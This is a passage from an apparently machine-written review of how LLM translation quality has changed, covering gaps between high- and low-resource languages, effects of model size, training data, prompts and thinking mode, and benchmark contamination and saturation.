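Published results often make even this impossible, because they give only group averages. On GEMBA, the 7B version of Hy-MT3 beat its predecessor in six of the seven groups of texts (p = 0.125). The Hunyuan team measured well over a thousand translation directions, but the seven averages don't show how many of them got worse.

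### The gap between languages since 2023

In the 2023 comparison by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4 did far worse in African and South Indian languages than in European ones. Later models have greatly narrowed that gap, at least in the languages that the usual tests include.

The early part of this change is clearest in scores for translation into English, because every FLORES direction into English uses the same reference sentences. Cui and colleagues classed 17 of their 27 languages as high-resource and three (Burmese, Khmer and Lao) as low-resource. GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 39.9 spBLEU points when translating from the high-resource languages and 7.9 from the low-resource ones, a gap of 32 points. GPT-4-turbo's gap was 15 points, almost entirely because it scored higher on the low-resource languages. The full version of NLLB, from 2022, had a gap of only 5 points.

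At that stage, language models had roughly caught up with NLLB on average, but not in NLLB's strongest languages. When translating from English, GPT-4-turbo beat NLLB in 13 of 27 languages. In Lao, GPT-4-turbo scored 11.2 and NLLB scored 29.6.

In 2023, Robinson and colleagues found that ChatGPT outscored the full NLLB in only 6% of low-resource languages. Models released over the next two years seem to have changed this. Skow and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade translations by GPT-5.2-chat and NLLB from 1 to 5 on meaning, fluency and two other criteria. GPT-5.2-chat averaged higher grades than NLLB on all four criteria in each of the 40 languages, including Wolof, Yoruba, Quechua and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan.

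The two results are not directly comparable. Robinson and colleagues measured word overlap with human references, while the other study used an LLM judge, which may be biased toward the style of another language model. The texts were short records about fictional people, which is a narrow test. Skow and colleagues also point out that a translation can beat NLLB's without being good. GPT-5.2-chat's lead was largest in Chinese, where NLLB is unusually weak, and smallest in Igbo, a Nigerian language.

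The Hunyuan team's results show the gap in late 2026 more directly. The table compares scores for translation between English and the 31 main languages with those for English and the 64 lower-resource ones. Only the GPT, Claude and Gemini models ran in thinking mode, which tends to raise scores.

| Model | Main languages, TransRubric | Lower-resource, TransRubric | Gap, TransRubric | Gap, GEMBA |
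|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | −0.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Hy-MT3, 30B | 94.8 | 92.7 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 93.2 | 85.8 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| Hy-MT2, 30B | 92.1 | 67.8 | 24.3 | 23.5 |
| Gemma 4, E2B | 84.9 | 59.1 | 25.8 | 27.2 |

For the strongest models, the gap has almost disappeared on TransRubric and is small on GEMBA. It remains wide for models small enough to run on a phone, such as Google's Gemma 4 E2B. Between Hy-MT2 and Hy-MT3, the gap shrank from 24 points to 2 with no large change in the number of parameters. How well a model translates a lower-resource language therefore depends heavily on whether the developer set out to support that language.

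These 64 languages are only loosely "lower-resource", however. They include Danish, Finnish and Swedish, which Skow and colleagues class as high-resource, but not Hausa, Igbo, Wolof, Yoruba or Zulu. A gap near zero on this list shows that, according to LLM judges, the best models now translate languages such as Icelandic and Kannada about as well as French, but it does not show the same for languages with much less text on the web.

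### Languages that most tests leave out

The Hunyuan team also left out three WMT26 directions, those from English into Ladin, Northern Sámi and Ligurian, which is also spoken in northern Italy. It left out the same three for both generations of its models, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the score of 85.63 covers only the easier part of the contest, and a reader could mistake it for a score on all of it.

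Teams that did attempt these languages did much more than prompt a general model. The conference programme published by Machine Translate includes a Northern Sámi system made by crossing dictionaries and adapting hand-written rules, and an agent that gives a language model explicit grammatical knowledge. A paper on Ligurian and Ladin is, according to its title, about the limits of adapting language models. Methods that the newest models have made unnecessary for German are still useful for these languages.

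The number of languages that some system claims to support has grown much faster than the number that anyone tests. Meta's Omnilingual MT covers more than 1,600, eight times as many as NLLB did in 2022. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is still under a quarter of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. It also warns that being listed as supported can mean little, because the training data for a language is typically a few thousand sentences of scripture and the standard tests may not include the language at all.

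As of August 2026, Nheengatu, an Amazonian language with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers, was missing from Omnilingual MT, NLLB-200, Google Translate and the current version of the FLORES benchmark. Carraro and colleagues collected about 14,500 sentence pairs in Portuguese and Nheengatu, many from the official translation of Brazil's constitution, and used them to retrain NLLB.

As of 2025, newer general models had not yet replaced NLLB, a 2022 system that predates ChatGPT, for translation into Indigenous languages of the Americas. Over five years of AmericasNLP, a contest for these languages, retrained versions of NLLB remained the strongest systems for translating into them. In 2025 only one team beat the organisers' NLLB baseline, in one language, by 0.82 points on chrF++.

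The Nheengatu project also shows that a test can miss an improvement. When the team added transcribed conversation and other new material to the training data, scores on speech rose by 24 to 27 chrF++ points, while scores on written text hardly changed. A benchmark like FLORES, which consists of written sentences, would have shown almost no difference between the two versions, even though the later one was far better for people who use Nheengatu mainly in speech.

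## How much of the gain comes from size, training data and the way a model is used?

Tencent's third generation of translation models handles the 64 added languages far better than the second did, with roughly the same number of parameters, so a larger network cannot be the reason. Most comparisons between an earlier and a later model are harder to interpret, because developers usually change the size of the network, the training text, the later tuning and the recommended prompt all at once. The difference in scores then reflects all of these changes together.

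### A later model trained with less computing power

OPT-175B and LLaMA2-7B make a good test case because Meta published the size and amount of training text for both. LLaMA2-7B came out 14 months later and is far smaller, yet it scored higher in 23 of the 24 language-group averages that Zhu and colleagues reported.

It also took less computing power to train. A standard estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

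C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model sees, counting repeats. To predict one token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which makes six in total.

Touvron and colleagues report training LLaMA2-7B on 2 trillion tokens, so C is 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²². The figure for OPT-175B is less certain. Zhang and colleagues describe a corpus of about 180 billion tokens, but they planned the learning rate (how strongly each training step changes the parameters) for 300 billion tokens, which would mean going through much of the corpus twice.

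| Model | Parameters | Tokens seen | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-7.5B | 7.5 billion | up to 500 billion | up to 67 | up to 2.3 × 10²² |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | 180 to 300 billion | 1.0 to 1.7 | 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 8.4 × 10²² |

On these figures, LLaMA2-7B used between 27% and 44% of OPT-175B's compute. Meta recorded 184,320 hours of chip time for the LLaMA2 run, so the LLaMA2 estimate implies about 127 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is plausible, because OPT's developers reached up to 147 trillion on the same type of chip.

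Neither size nor compute can therefore explain why LLaMA2-7B translates better than OPT-175B. One possible explanation is that it was trained on more text per parameter, at least 166 times as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues, who built OPT-175B, acknowledged that models like it may be under-trained, citing a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues. Touvron and colleagues found no sign of saturation in LLaMA2-7B's training even after 2 trillion tokens.

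Meta also cleaned LLaMA2's training data more thoroughly than the first LLaMA's, changed the mix of sources and gave more weight to the most factual ones. The uneven gains suggest that the languages in the data mattered too. LLaMA2-7B led OPT-175B by 12 to 13 points for Slavic languages, but by only 2 to 4 points for Germanic and Romance ones. If LLaMA2 were simply a better network, its lead should have been more even across languages.

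*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) quotes a description of the first LLaMA's training text, which says the Wikipedia portion covers 20 languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script, eight of them Slavic. LLaMA2 may have been trained on the same text, but nobody outside Meta can confirm it. *Dolma* (2024), which summarises what developers have disclosed about their training data, found almost nothing on the sources of LLaMA2's.

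Other languages made up a tiny share of LLaMA2's training data. *All Languages Matter* (2023) lists 0.17% for German and 0.13% each for Russian and Chinese. Arabic and Hebrew are missing from Meta's own table, which means they had less than 0.005%, as *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) points out. But a small share of a large corpus can still be a lot of text. If the shares refer to tokens, LLaMA2 was trained on about 2.6 billion tokens of Russian, enough to fill thousands of books.

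These two models alone cannot show how much each cause contributed. The first LLaMA gives some indication, because its 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 1 trillion tokens, half as many as LLaMA2. In the five-language test described earlier, LLaMA2 scored 3.4 BLEU points higher than the first LLaMA in translation into English and showed no clear gain in translation from English. The gain from doubling the training text, together with the other changes, was therefore much smaller than LLaMA2's lead over OPT in Slavic languages.

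Meta also released a 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT. Comparing it with OPT-175B would show the effect of size with the same training text. Comparing it with LLaMA2-7B would remove the difference in size, but would not separate the effect of the amount of training text from the effect of the kind of text.

### Translations that nobody planned to include

XGLM-7.5B clearly beat LLaMA2-7B in Indo-Aryan and Dravidian languages with about a quarter of the compute, so which languages are in the training text can matter more than how much text there is. To see how much text a language needs, Zhu and colleagues compared XGLM's scores with the amount of training text in each language. XGLM translated Catalan and Swahili moderately well, although its corpus had less than 1% as much text in either as in English. It could also translate Occitan and Asturian, which its developers had not included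 in the corpus. Both are close relatives of Catalan and Spanish, so this is weak evidence that XGLM could translate a missing language with no close relatives in the corpus.

A language with more text on the web also tends to have more translations there, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for translations in the training text of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM's developers had not deliberately added any. The researchers first searched for passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, then used a multilingual network to find sentences in the two languages with nearly the same meaning.

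PaLM's training data contained more than 30 million translated pairs. Only 0.34% of its passages included one, but each of the 44 languages had thousands. The pairs were also good enough to learn from. A small French–English system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 BLEU, close to the 38.1 scored by one trained on the same number of standard WMT pairs. Across languages, the number of passages with translations correlated strongly (0.94) with the number of passages in that language alone. XGLM's scores could therefore reflect either the amount of translated text or the amount of text in each language alone.

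To separate the two, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on data with and without the translations. They replaced the translations they removed with other text so that every model was trained on the same amount. The table shows the average scores for French, German, Spanish and Italian, with five example translations in the prompt.

| | 1B, without translations | 1B, with translations | 8B, without translations | 8B, with translations |
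|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English (BLEU) | 8.9 | 14.8 | 27.4 | 30.4 |
| From English (chrF) | 18.7 | 30.9 | 44.7 | 47.7 |

Translations made up about 0.5% of the training examples. Removing them lowered the 1B model's score for translating into English by 40%, but the 8B model's by only 10%. Size had the bigger effect, since the 8B model without translations scored almost twice as high as the 1B model with them.

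The table also shows why there may be no single figure for how much of the gain comes from size. The score into English rises by 21.5 points from the weakest of the four models to the strongest. Starting from the weakest, adding translations first gives 5.9 points, and then increasing size gives 15.6. In the opposite order, size gives 18.5 points and translations give 3.0. Size therefore accounts for 73% or 86% of the gain, depending on the order, because the translations help the larger model less.

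PaLM is over 60 times larger than the bigger test model, and the effect of accidental translations may be even smaller at that size. Many developers now add translations to the training data deliberately. Cui and colleagues, for example, collected 3.4 billion cleaned sentence pairs to retrain Google's Gemma 2 for translation in 28 languages.

### How far more text and more parameters help

More text does not always improve translation. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on ordinary web text and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy further on translated sentences and measured how well it translated. When the web text contained equal amounts of both languages, the score followed a law of the form

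f(D) = (log(A × D^α))^β

where D is the amount of web text and A, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. If β is 1, the formula becomes log A + α log D, and every doubling of the text adds the same number of points. Going from 100 to 200 billion tokens would then help as much as going from 1 to 2 billion.

The law did not hold when the web text was less suited to the task. With only English web text, scores for English to French sometimes fluctuated or fell as training went on. The model still kept getting better at predicting the next token of the translations, so a developer who tracked only that measure could have missed the problem. More web text also made little difference when the model was later trained on a very large set of translations.

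To describe how well the web text suits a pair of languages, Isik and colleagues proposed an alignment score:

alignment = P₁ × P₂ + 0.7 × P₁ + 0.8 × P₂

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of the source and target languages. An even mix of two languages scores 1, and English text alone scores 0.7 for English to French. The score does not work for highly multilingual models. XGLM's corpus was 32.6% English, so for translation from English it would score below an all-English corpus unless the target language filled more than 40% of it. Yet XGLM translates many languages better than models trained mostly on English.

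A more basic reason not to apply the law directly to general models is that they may be given only a few translation examples, in the prompt. After training on web text, Isik and colleagues' models were trained further on between 312 million and 21 billion tokens of translation data.

Newer results from Tencent show the effects of both model size and model generation. The table gives TransRubric scores from *Hy-MT3* for three kinds of text.

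| Model | English with 31 main languages | Texts from real use | Difficult Chinese–English texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT2, 1.8B | 82.8 | 76.9 | 68.1 |
| Hy-MT2, 7B | 90.0 | 81.0 | 73.2 |
| Hy-MT2, 30B | 92.1 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| Hy-MT3, 1.8B | 88.2 | 84.5 | 76.4 |
| Hy-MT3, 7B | 93.6 | 89.1 | 83.9 |
| Hy-MT3, 30B | 94.8 | 91.3 | 88.9 |

The smallest new model scored slightly higher than the largest old one on texts from real use. It did not do so on the other two sets, and in the main languages it scored below even the old 7B model. The much larger Qwen3.8-Max scored 92.3 on the difficult texts, which are long and require specialist knowledge. Tencent's explanation is that large networks can store more knowledge about the world. If so, a better training method can make up for a model's small size more easily on everyday text than on a legal or scientific document.

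### Retraining a general model for translation

A developer can also keep the size fixed and retrain a general model on translations. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google did this with Gemma 3 in two stages. Google first trained the model on human and synthetic translations. To make the synthetic ones, it used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 128 translations of each text and a MetricX metric to select the best. In the second stage, Google used reinforcement learning to reward translations that scored well on several measures, including MetricX.

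The 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma beat the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on automatic metrics covering 55 translation directions, a result Google highlighted. But it did worse than the larger model when Google had professional translators mark errors in ten directions using the MQM method.

| | TranslateGemma 12B | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 3.60 | 4.04 | 3.09 |
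| COMET-22 (higher is better) | 83.5 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| Human MQM, average of ten directions (lower is better) | 7.94 | 6.43 | 5.85 |

The translators gave TranslateGemma 12B a worse score than Gemma 3 27B in seven of the ten directions, a better one in two and the same in one. From English into Serbian, it averaged 15.8 penalty points, compared with 10.4 for the larger model. The conflict with MetricX is not very surprising, since Google trained TranslateGemma to score well on a version of that metric. On COMET-22, which was not one of the training rewards, the smaller model led by only 0.4 points.

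Comparing the two 27B models gives a better idea of what retraining achieved, because they are the same size. TranslateGemma did better in seven directions, and its average penalty was 9% lower, compared with a 24% improvement in its MetricX score. The two figures come from different texts, so they are only roughly comparable. In Japanese to English, retraining made the translations worse, mainly because of mistranslated names. Retraining probably improved Gemma 3 overall, but the human ratings do not support the claim that retraining made up for having fewer than half the parameters.

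### How much depends on the prompt

Researchers can also raise or lower a model's score by changing only the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tried 14 prompt templates on XGLM-7.5B, each with eight example translations, in the six directions between English, German and Russian. The best template, X=Y, averaged 25.1 BLEU, while the worst, which put the language's name and a colon before each sentence, averaged 9.9.

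That gap of 15 points (up to 16 in the paper's text) is larger than LLaMA2-7B's lead over OPT-175B in any language group. The template's wording mattered surprisingly little. A template that linked a German sentence to its English translation with the words "can be summarized as" scored 25.1, the same as the best one. But when the example sentences did not match their supposed translations, XGLM failed almost completely. It seems to have learned the task from the examples rather than the instruction.

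Zhu and colleagues tested the templates only on XGLM, then used the template that worked best on it for all eight models. The other models may have done better with a different template, so the study could understate their lead over XGLM. The template that worked worst on XGLM is commonly used with other models, including PaLM.

Briakou and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt affected PaLM's translations only when the prompt contained no examples. In that case, writing the language names in the languages themselves ("Français" instead of "French") raised PaLM's average score for translation out of English from 31.1 to 45.0 chrF. It also raised the share of output in the right language from 69% to 97%. With five examples, PaLM scored 50.3 with either prompt.

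Giving a model a few examples is therefore a sensible precaution, though XGLM's results show that it is not always enough. Adding more eventually stops helping. Cui and colleagues saw steep gains up to five examples and little improvement after that for most models. Zhu and colleagues saw XGLM's scores level off after eight examples and usually start to fall by 32, the number its developers had used.

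### Thinking first and trying again

Newer models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before translating, and this affects their scores. *Hy-MT3* reports results for ten models with this mode on and off, so its effect can be measured within the same model. The table shows seven of these models.

| Model | TransRubric, off | TransRubric, on | GEMBA, off | GEMBA, on |
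|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.27 | 94.09 | 78.98 | 82.68 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 86.01 | 92.13 | 81.47 | 82.77 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.02 | 91.45 | 81.08 | 82.56 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 76.50 | 87.52 | 76.68 | 79.11 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.55 | 79.94 | 73.84 | 76.70 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 75.87 | 84.81 | 75.66 | 77.79 |
| Gemma 4, E4B | 59.95 | 61.61 | 61.63 | 63.06 |

All ten models scored higher with thinking on, according to both measures, but the size of the gain depends on the measure. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 9.8 points on TransRubric but 3.7 on GEMBA. It is also one of TransRubric's two judges, which could inflate its gain. That can't be the whole explanation, since Kimi-K3.1-Pro also gained more on TransRubric (6.1 points) than on GEMBA (1.3).

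The two measures disagree most about Mandarin and the minority languages of China. On TransRubric, these languages account for more than half of DeepSeek's total gain, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 improved on them by 22 points with thinking on. On GEMBA, Gemma's score for the same languages fell slightly, from 55.4 to 55.3, and four of the other nine models scored a little lower too. It is unclear whether thinking helps much in these languages. In the main FLORES languages, both measures show an improvement for nearly every model, though the improvement is small on GEMBA.

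Whether thinking is on or off can change which of two generations scores higher. With thinking off for both models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 5 points above the older Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on TransRubric. But with thinking on, the older model scored 3.4 points above the newer one with thinking off, and the two tied on GEMBA. If a study ran each model in its default mode, a difference in settings could look like progress between generations.

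Thinking also costs more. *Hy-MT3* estimates the compute for a translation as

2 × (parameters used per token) × (tokens written)

A model that uses 3 billion parameters per token needs 0.9 trillion operations to write a translation of 150 tokens. If it first writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to 9.9 trillion, or 11 times as much. In Tencent's tests, translating with reasoning typically took from a few times to more than ten times as much compute as translating without it.

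Other evidence on reasoning is less favourable. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis, 2025) tested 12 models on English sentences whose French translation depends on the previous sentence. For example, the French pronoun for "it", referring to a river, must be feminine if the previous sentence translates "river" as *rivière*, but masculine if it uses *fleuve*. The models chose between a right and a wrong translation, with or without instructions to reason step by step.

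In the final pronoun test by Ataee and colleagues, only GPT-4o improved by more than one percentage point with reasoning, among the five models with detailed results. With the same background prompt, its accuracy rose from 92% to 97%. DeepSeek-R1 went from 80% to 81%, while GPT-4 fell from 95% to 88%, Phi-4 from 92% to 87% and GPT-4-turbo from 88% to 84%. The test had only about 100 items, so a change of 5 points could be chance. Ataee and colleagues concluded that reasoning helps mainly models that are already strong, but GPT-4 was the most accurate of the five without reasoning and its accuracy fell the most.

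A model can also translate the same text several times. For WMT26, the UvA-MT team had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each write eight versions of every translation, each meant to improve on the last. Gemini then compared the versions in pairs, in both orders, and the version with the best record won. Each text took 16 translations and 142 comparisons.

In earlier tests with GPT-4o-mini, writing versions one after another and then choosing the best worked better than choosing among independent attempts. The team chose translations with one COMET metric and scored them with another, so the human ratings from WMT26 are more convincing evidence. Kanojia and colleagues calculated that UvA-MT was 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 in one group of passages and level with it in the other. Repeated attempts may therefore have made up for using the earlier GPT-5.4, although the ratings do not show how well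 GPT-5.4 would have done with a single attempt.

Extra attempts help only if something can tell which one is best. The UvA-MT team took texts from the 2025 contest, each with eight translations that people had rated, and checked how often language models and conventional metrics picked the one people rated highest. Picking at random would succeed 12.5% of the time. From English into Russian, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 36% to 37% of the time, while no conventional metric exceeded 17.5%. From English into Chinese, the two models succeeded 18% to 22% of the time, and the best metric 18%. Annotators had agreed poorly on Chinese in that contest, so the human ratings may explain part of the low success rates.

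Reasoning did little to improve this judging. It raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.224 to 0.231 in Chinese and from 0.306 to 0.308 in Russian, and it made GPT-4o-mini a worse judge in both languages. The team used Gemini without reasoning for its final entry.

### Comparisons that isolate a cause

The simplest way to rule out size is to compare models of about the same size. Cui and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all released between April and September 2024, on the same sentences with the same prompt. In translation from English, their average spBLEU scores ranged from 17.0 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 33.1 for Gemma2-9B. The newest, Qwen2.5-7B, came fourth. Neither size nor a few months' difference in release date can account for the 16-point gap.

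Training data is a likely cause, and so is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Cui and colleagues measured how many tokens each model uses for a sentence compared with its English version. The open models used far more for Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which makes those languages slower to process. Gemma2-9B used the fewest in almost every language and also translated best of the six models. These two results may be connected, but Gemma2 differs from the other models in many other ways.

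Training compute depends on both a model's size and the number of tokens it is trained on, so models of equal size can differ in compute. With the same training compute as LLaMA2-7B, a model with 175 billion parameters could be trained on only 80 billion tokens, less than half of OPT's corpus. To find the best use of a fixed compute budget, researchers therefore have to train several models with different combinations of size and token count. Briakou and colleagues instead kept the text constant, so their 8B model used about eight times the compute of their 1B model. Their result reflects both the larger size and the extra compute, and they noted that the larger model probably needed more text.

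Researchers can isolate the effect of training data by starting from one model and changing only the text. Cui and colleagues planned such a test with Gemma2-9B. They allotted 2 billion tokens to each language and varied the mix of translated and ordinary text, from no translated text to all translated text, with three mixes in between. Low-resource languages did not always have enough text to fill the quota, so this design does not keep everything else equal. The recipe they finally chose gives priority to translated text.

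Using the same prompt for every model may favour one of them. A fairer method is to test several prompts on each model, the same number for each, with a separate set of sentences, and then use each model's best prompt in the final test. Researchers should also report whether thinking mode was on and how many attempts each model had, or fix a limit on compute per translation.

Outsiders can do only the last of these with closed models. *MEXA* (2024) notes that developers rarely document the languages in their training data in full, and treats LLaMA2 as an exception. Lacking figures for ChatGPT, *All Languages Matter* used those for GPT-3, an older model whose training data was 92.65% English. *Dolma* reports that "next to nothing" is known about the data behind Claude. Without model sizes and token counts, outsiders cannot estimate training compute with the formula above, and without the training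 text, they cannot remove part of it and retrain the model.

Researchers can still change the prompt, the number of attempts and, where the company allows it, the amount of thinking, but only while the company offers that version of the model. OpenAI has already withdrawn the version of GPT-4 that Zhu and colleagues tested.

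## What happens to a trend when the test is too easy or has leaked into the training data?

Even when two models are run with the same prompt, settings and compute, the test itself can distort the comparison. If a model's training data includes the test texts or their translations, the model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. This problem, called contamination, tends to make progress look faster than it is. A test can also be so easy that every good model scores near the top, which leaves a better model little room to score higher. This is called saturation, and it makes progress look slower than it is.

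### How a public test gets into training data

FLORES-200 has been on the web since 2022, so a developer who downloads a large part of the web may download it by accident. Developers also deliberately gather collections of translations, some of which contain test sets. Filters can remove exact copies of known test sentences but are more likely to miss altered ones.

Later models are more exposed because a model trained before a test came out cannot have seen its translations. If c is the number of points a model gains from having seen the test, then

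measured gain = true gain + (c_new − c_old)

When the older model predates the test, c_old is zero and all of c_new looks like progress. The risk is smaller when both models are recent. Tencent released Hy-MT2 and Hy-MT3 in the same year, about four years after FLORES-200, so release date alone gives neither much of an advantage. A comparison between a model from 2021 and one from 2026 is more doubtful.

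Zhu and colleagues left BLOOMZ out of their main results because its tuning data included FLORES-200. To show how much this could matter, they took 1,000 English sentences from news published between August and October 2023 and had experts translate them into Chinese. BLOOMZ did much worse on this new set, NEWS2023, than on FLORES-101. The other models scored about the same on both.

The other models matter here because BLOOMZ's drop could otherwise mean that the news sentences were harder. With a model B that has not seen the public test, the advantage that model A got from seeing it is roughly

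c_A ≈ [A(public) − A(fresh)] − [B(public) − B(fresh)]

The result offers some reassurance about the 2023 rankings, but it covers only English to Chinese. GPT-4 gained most in languages such as Tamil and Amharic, where a leaked test could matter more because a model has less other text to learn from.

A suitable model B is hard to find for current models, since nearly all of them came out long after FLORES. *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used GEMBA to score 22 systems on English-to-Chinese translations of both FLORES-200 and the WMT25 texts. Scores were lower on WMT25 than on FLORES by 4.7 points for GPT-5.5, 4.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 4.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5.0 for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. None of these four models stands out as BLOOMZ did.

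The similar drops in score are weak evidence that the four systems had not trained on FLORES, because their scores would also drop by similar amounts if all four had seen it to a similar extent. The WMT25 texts were also public by 2026, so they were no longer fresh. A large drop would not prove contamination either. Microsoft Translator scored 16.7 points lower on WMT25 than on FLORES, most likely because it translates difficult text less well.

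### Galen's Greek

A model cannot have memorised a translation that nobody has published. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on both a translated and an untranslated work by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. *On Mixtures*, which sets out his theory of bodily qualities, has two recent English translations. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds*, a huge collection of recipes for plasters and ointments, has never been translated into English.

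The models translated ten passages of about 215 words from each work. Specialists marked the errors without knowing which model had made them, and agreed on how serious each one was. The score for a passage was

100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) ÷ words

so one critical error in a 215-word passage cost 11.6 points. The average was 95.2 for *On Mixtures* and 79.9 for the drug recipes.

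Two of the ten recipe passages account for most of the 15-point gap, so it is weaker evidence of memorisation than its size suggests. Both are full of names for minerals and plants, and GPT-5 scored zero on one. More than 40% of the vocabulary in these two passages was rare or missing in a large collection of ancient Greek, and no other passage exceeded 24%. Without them, the recipe average rises to 91.4 and the gap shrinks to 3.8 points. The other eight recipe passages also had more rare words than *On Mixtures* (19% against 14%), so difficulty may explain part of the remaining gap too.

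The wording of the translations gives more support to memorisation. BLEU averaged 33.3 for *On Mixtures* and 17.1 for the recipes, and leaving out the two worst passages hardly changed the gap. Picking up phrases from the published translations would produce such a gap, though Zainaldin and colleagues point out that the gap is not proof. *On Mixtures* was also scored against two reference translations and the recipes against only one, which favours *On Mixtures*. Against either published translation alone, the scores stayed between 13 and 36, whereas the team would expect word-for-word copying to score above 50. The models may well have borrowed some phrasing, but the study gives little reason to think this is why *On Mixtures* came out more accurate.

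### Ways to limit contamination

To keep its tests out of training data, WMT uses new texts each year. For the 2025 contest, Kocmi and colleagues collected news from February of that year and social media posts from March and April. The two Japanese short stories were older, from 1938 and 1942, but the organisers commissioned new translations of them. New texts protect a test only until the organisers publish them with their translations.

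A new test can also use reference translations that were already public. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's annual reports for 2015 to 2024. The authority had already published these reports online in both English and Chinese, so a model could have trained on the translations that the organisers used as references. The systems still fell short on this test, so any leak was not enough to make it easy.

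A private test can stay the same for years without leaking onto the web, which would make it better suited to measuring a trend. But outsiders cannot check the texts or the references for mistakes. Anyone who tests a closed model also has to send the sentences to its developer and trust the company not to train on them.

Researchers can also check for memorisation directly. A developer can search the training data for test sentences, but outsiders can only query the model. For instance, they can give it the first half of a reference translation and check whether it completes the rest word for word. An exact match on a long, unusual sentence is strong evidence that the translation was in the training data. A failed completion is only weak evidence that it was absent, because training on a translation may improve a model's score even if the model cannot reproduce it.

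Another option is to reword the source texts. A model that relied on memory should do worse on the reworded version, provided that rewording does not make the text harder to translate. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder et al., 2026) suggests that rewording need not do so. In its experiment, Llama 3.1 rewrote English passages from WMT25, and NLLB translated both versions into German. People rated the translations of the originals at 56.5 out of 100 and those of the rewrites at 57.6. NLLB is three years older than the texts, so it could not have memorised them. If a newer model scored several points lower on the rewrites than on the originals, that would be good reason to suspect contamination.

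### Why scores bunch together near the top

All 22 systems in Li and colleagues' test scored between 87.3 and 95.1 points on GEMBA when translating FLORES-200 from Chinese into English. Seven were within one point of the leader, including the fairly small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Sampling error alone could change the order of systems this close together.

Easy sentences shrink the difference between models' average scores. If two models translate 90% of a test perfectly and one scores 20 points higher on the remaining 10%, their averages differ by only 2 points. As models improve, the share of sentences that both translate perfectly grows, so the same improvement on hard text has less effect on the average.

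Flawed reference translations further limit how much improvement a test can show. In WMT's 2025 contest, human judges ranked the English-to-Chinese reference below the translations of ten systems. A metric that compares wording gives its top score to an exact copy of the reference, so a system can lose points by improving on it. The problem may be worse in Maasai, where judges gave the human translation 9.6 points out of 100. WMT's automatic selection of systems for Maasai relied entirely on similarity to that translation. However, the Maasai judges agreed so little with each other that the low score may reflect unreliable ratings rather than a poor translation.

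Automatic metrics are also less informative when every translation is good. Zainaldin and colleagues compared seven metrics with their specialists' scores. On the drug recipes, where quality varied widely, the best metric correlated with those scores at 0.85. On *On Mixtures*, where nearly all the translations were good, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.13, so no metric could be used to distinguish a better translation from a slightly worse one.

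Translation tests are saturated for some languages and tasks but not others. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that most leading models did well on sequences of East Asian, Near Eastern or Central European languages. On harder material, some models scored close to zero, including Qwen3-235B at 0.2. Semenov and colleagues found a similar contrast between short and long texts. The best systems used nearly every required term correctly when they translated single sentences about software with a small dictionary of those terms. Financial documents of up to 2,000 words, with dictionaries of up to 1,000 entries, were still difficult.

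### How WMT chose harder texts

Kocmi and colleagues subtitled their report on the 2025 contest "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". They argued that ordinary texts no longer challenged modern systems, so the contest needed texts on which good systems still make mistakes. For English news, they used only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than plain reports.

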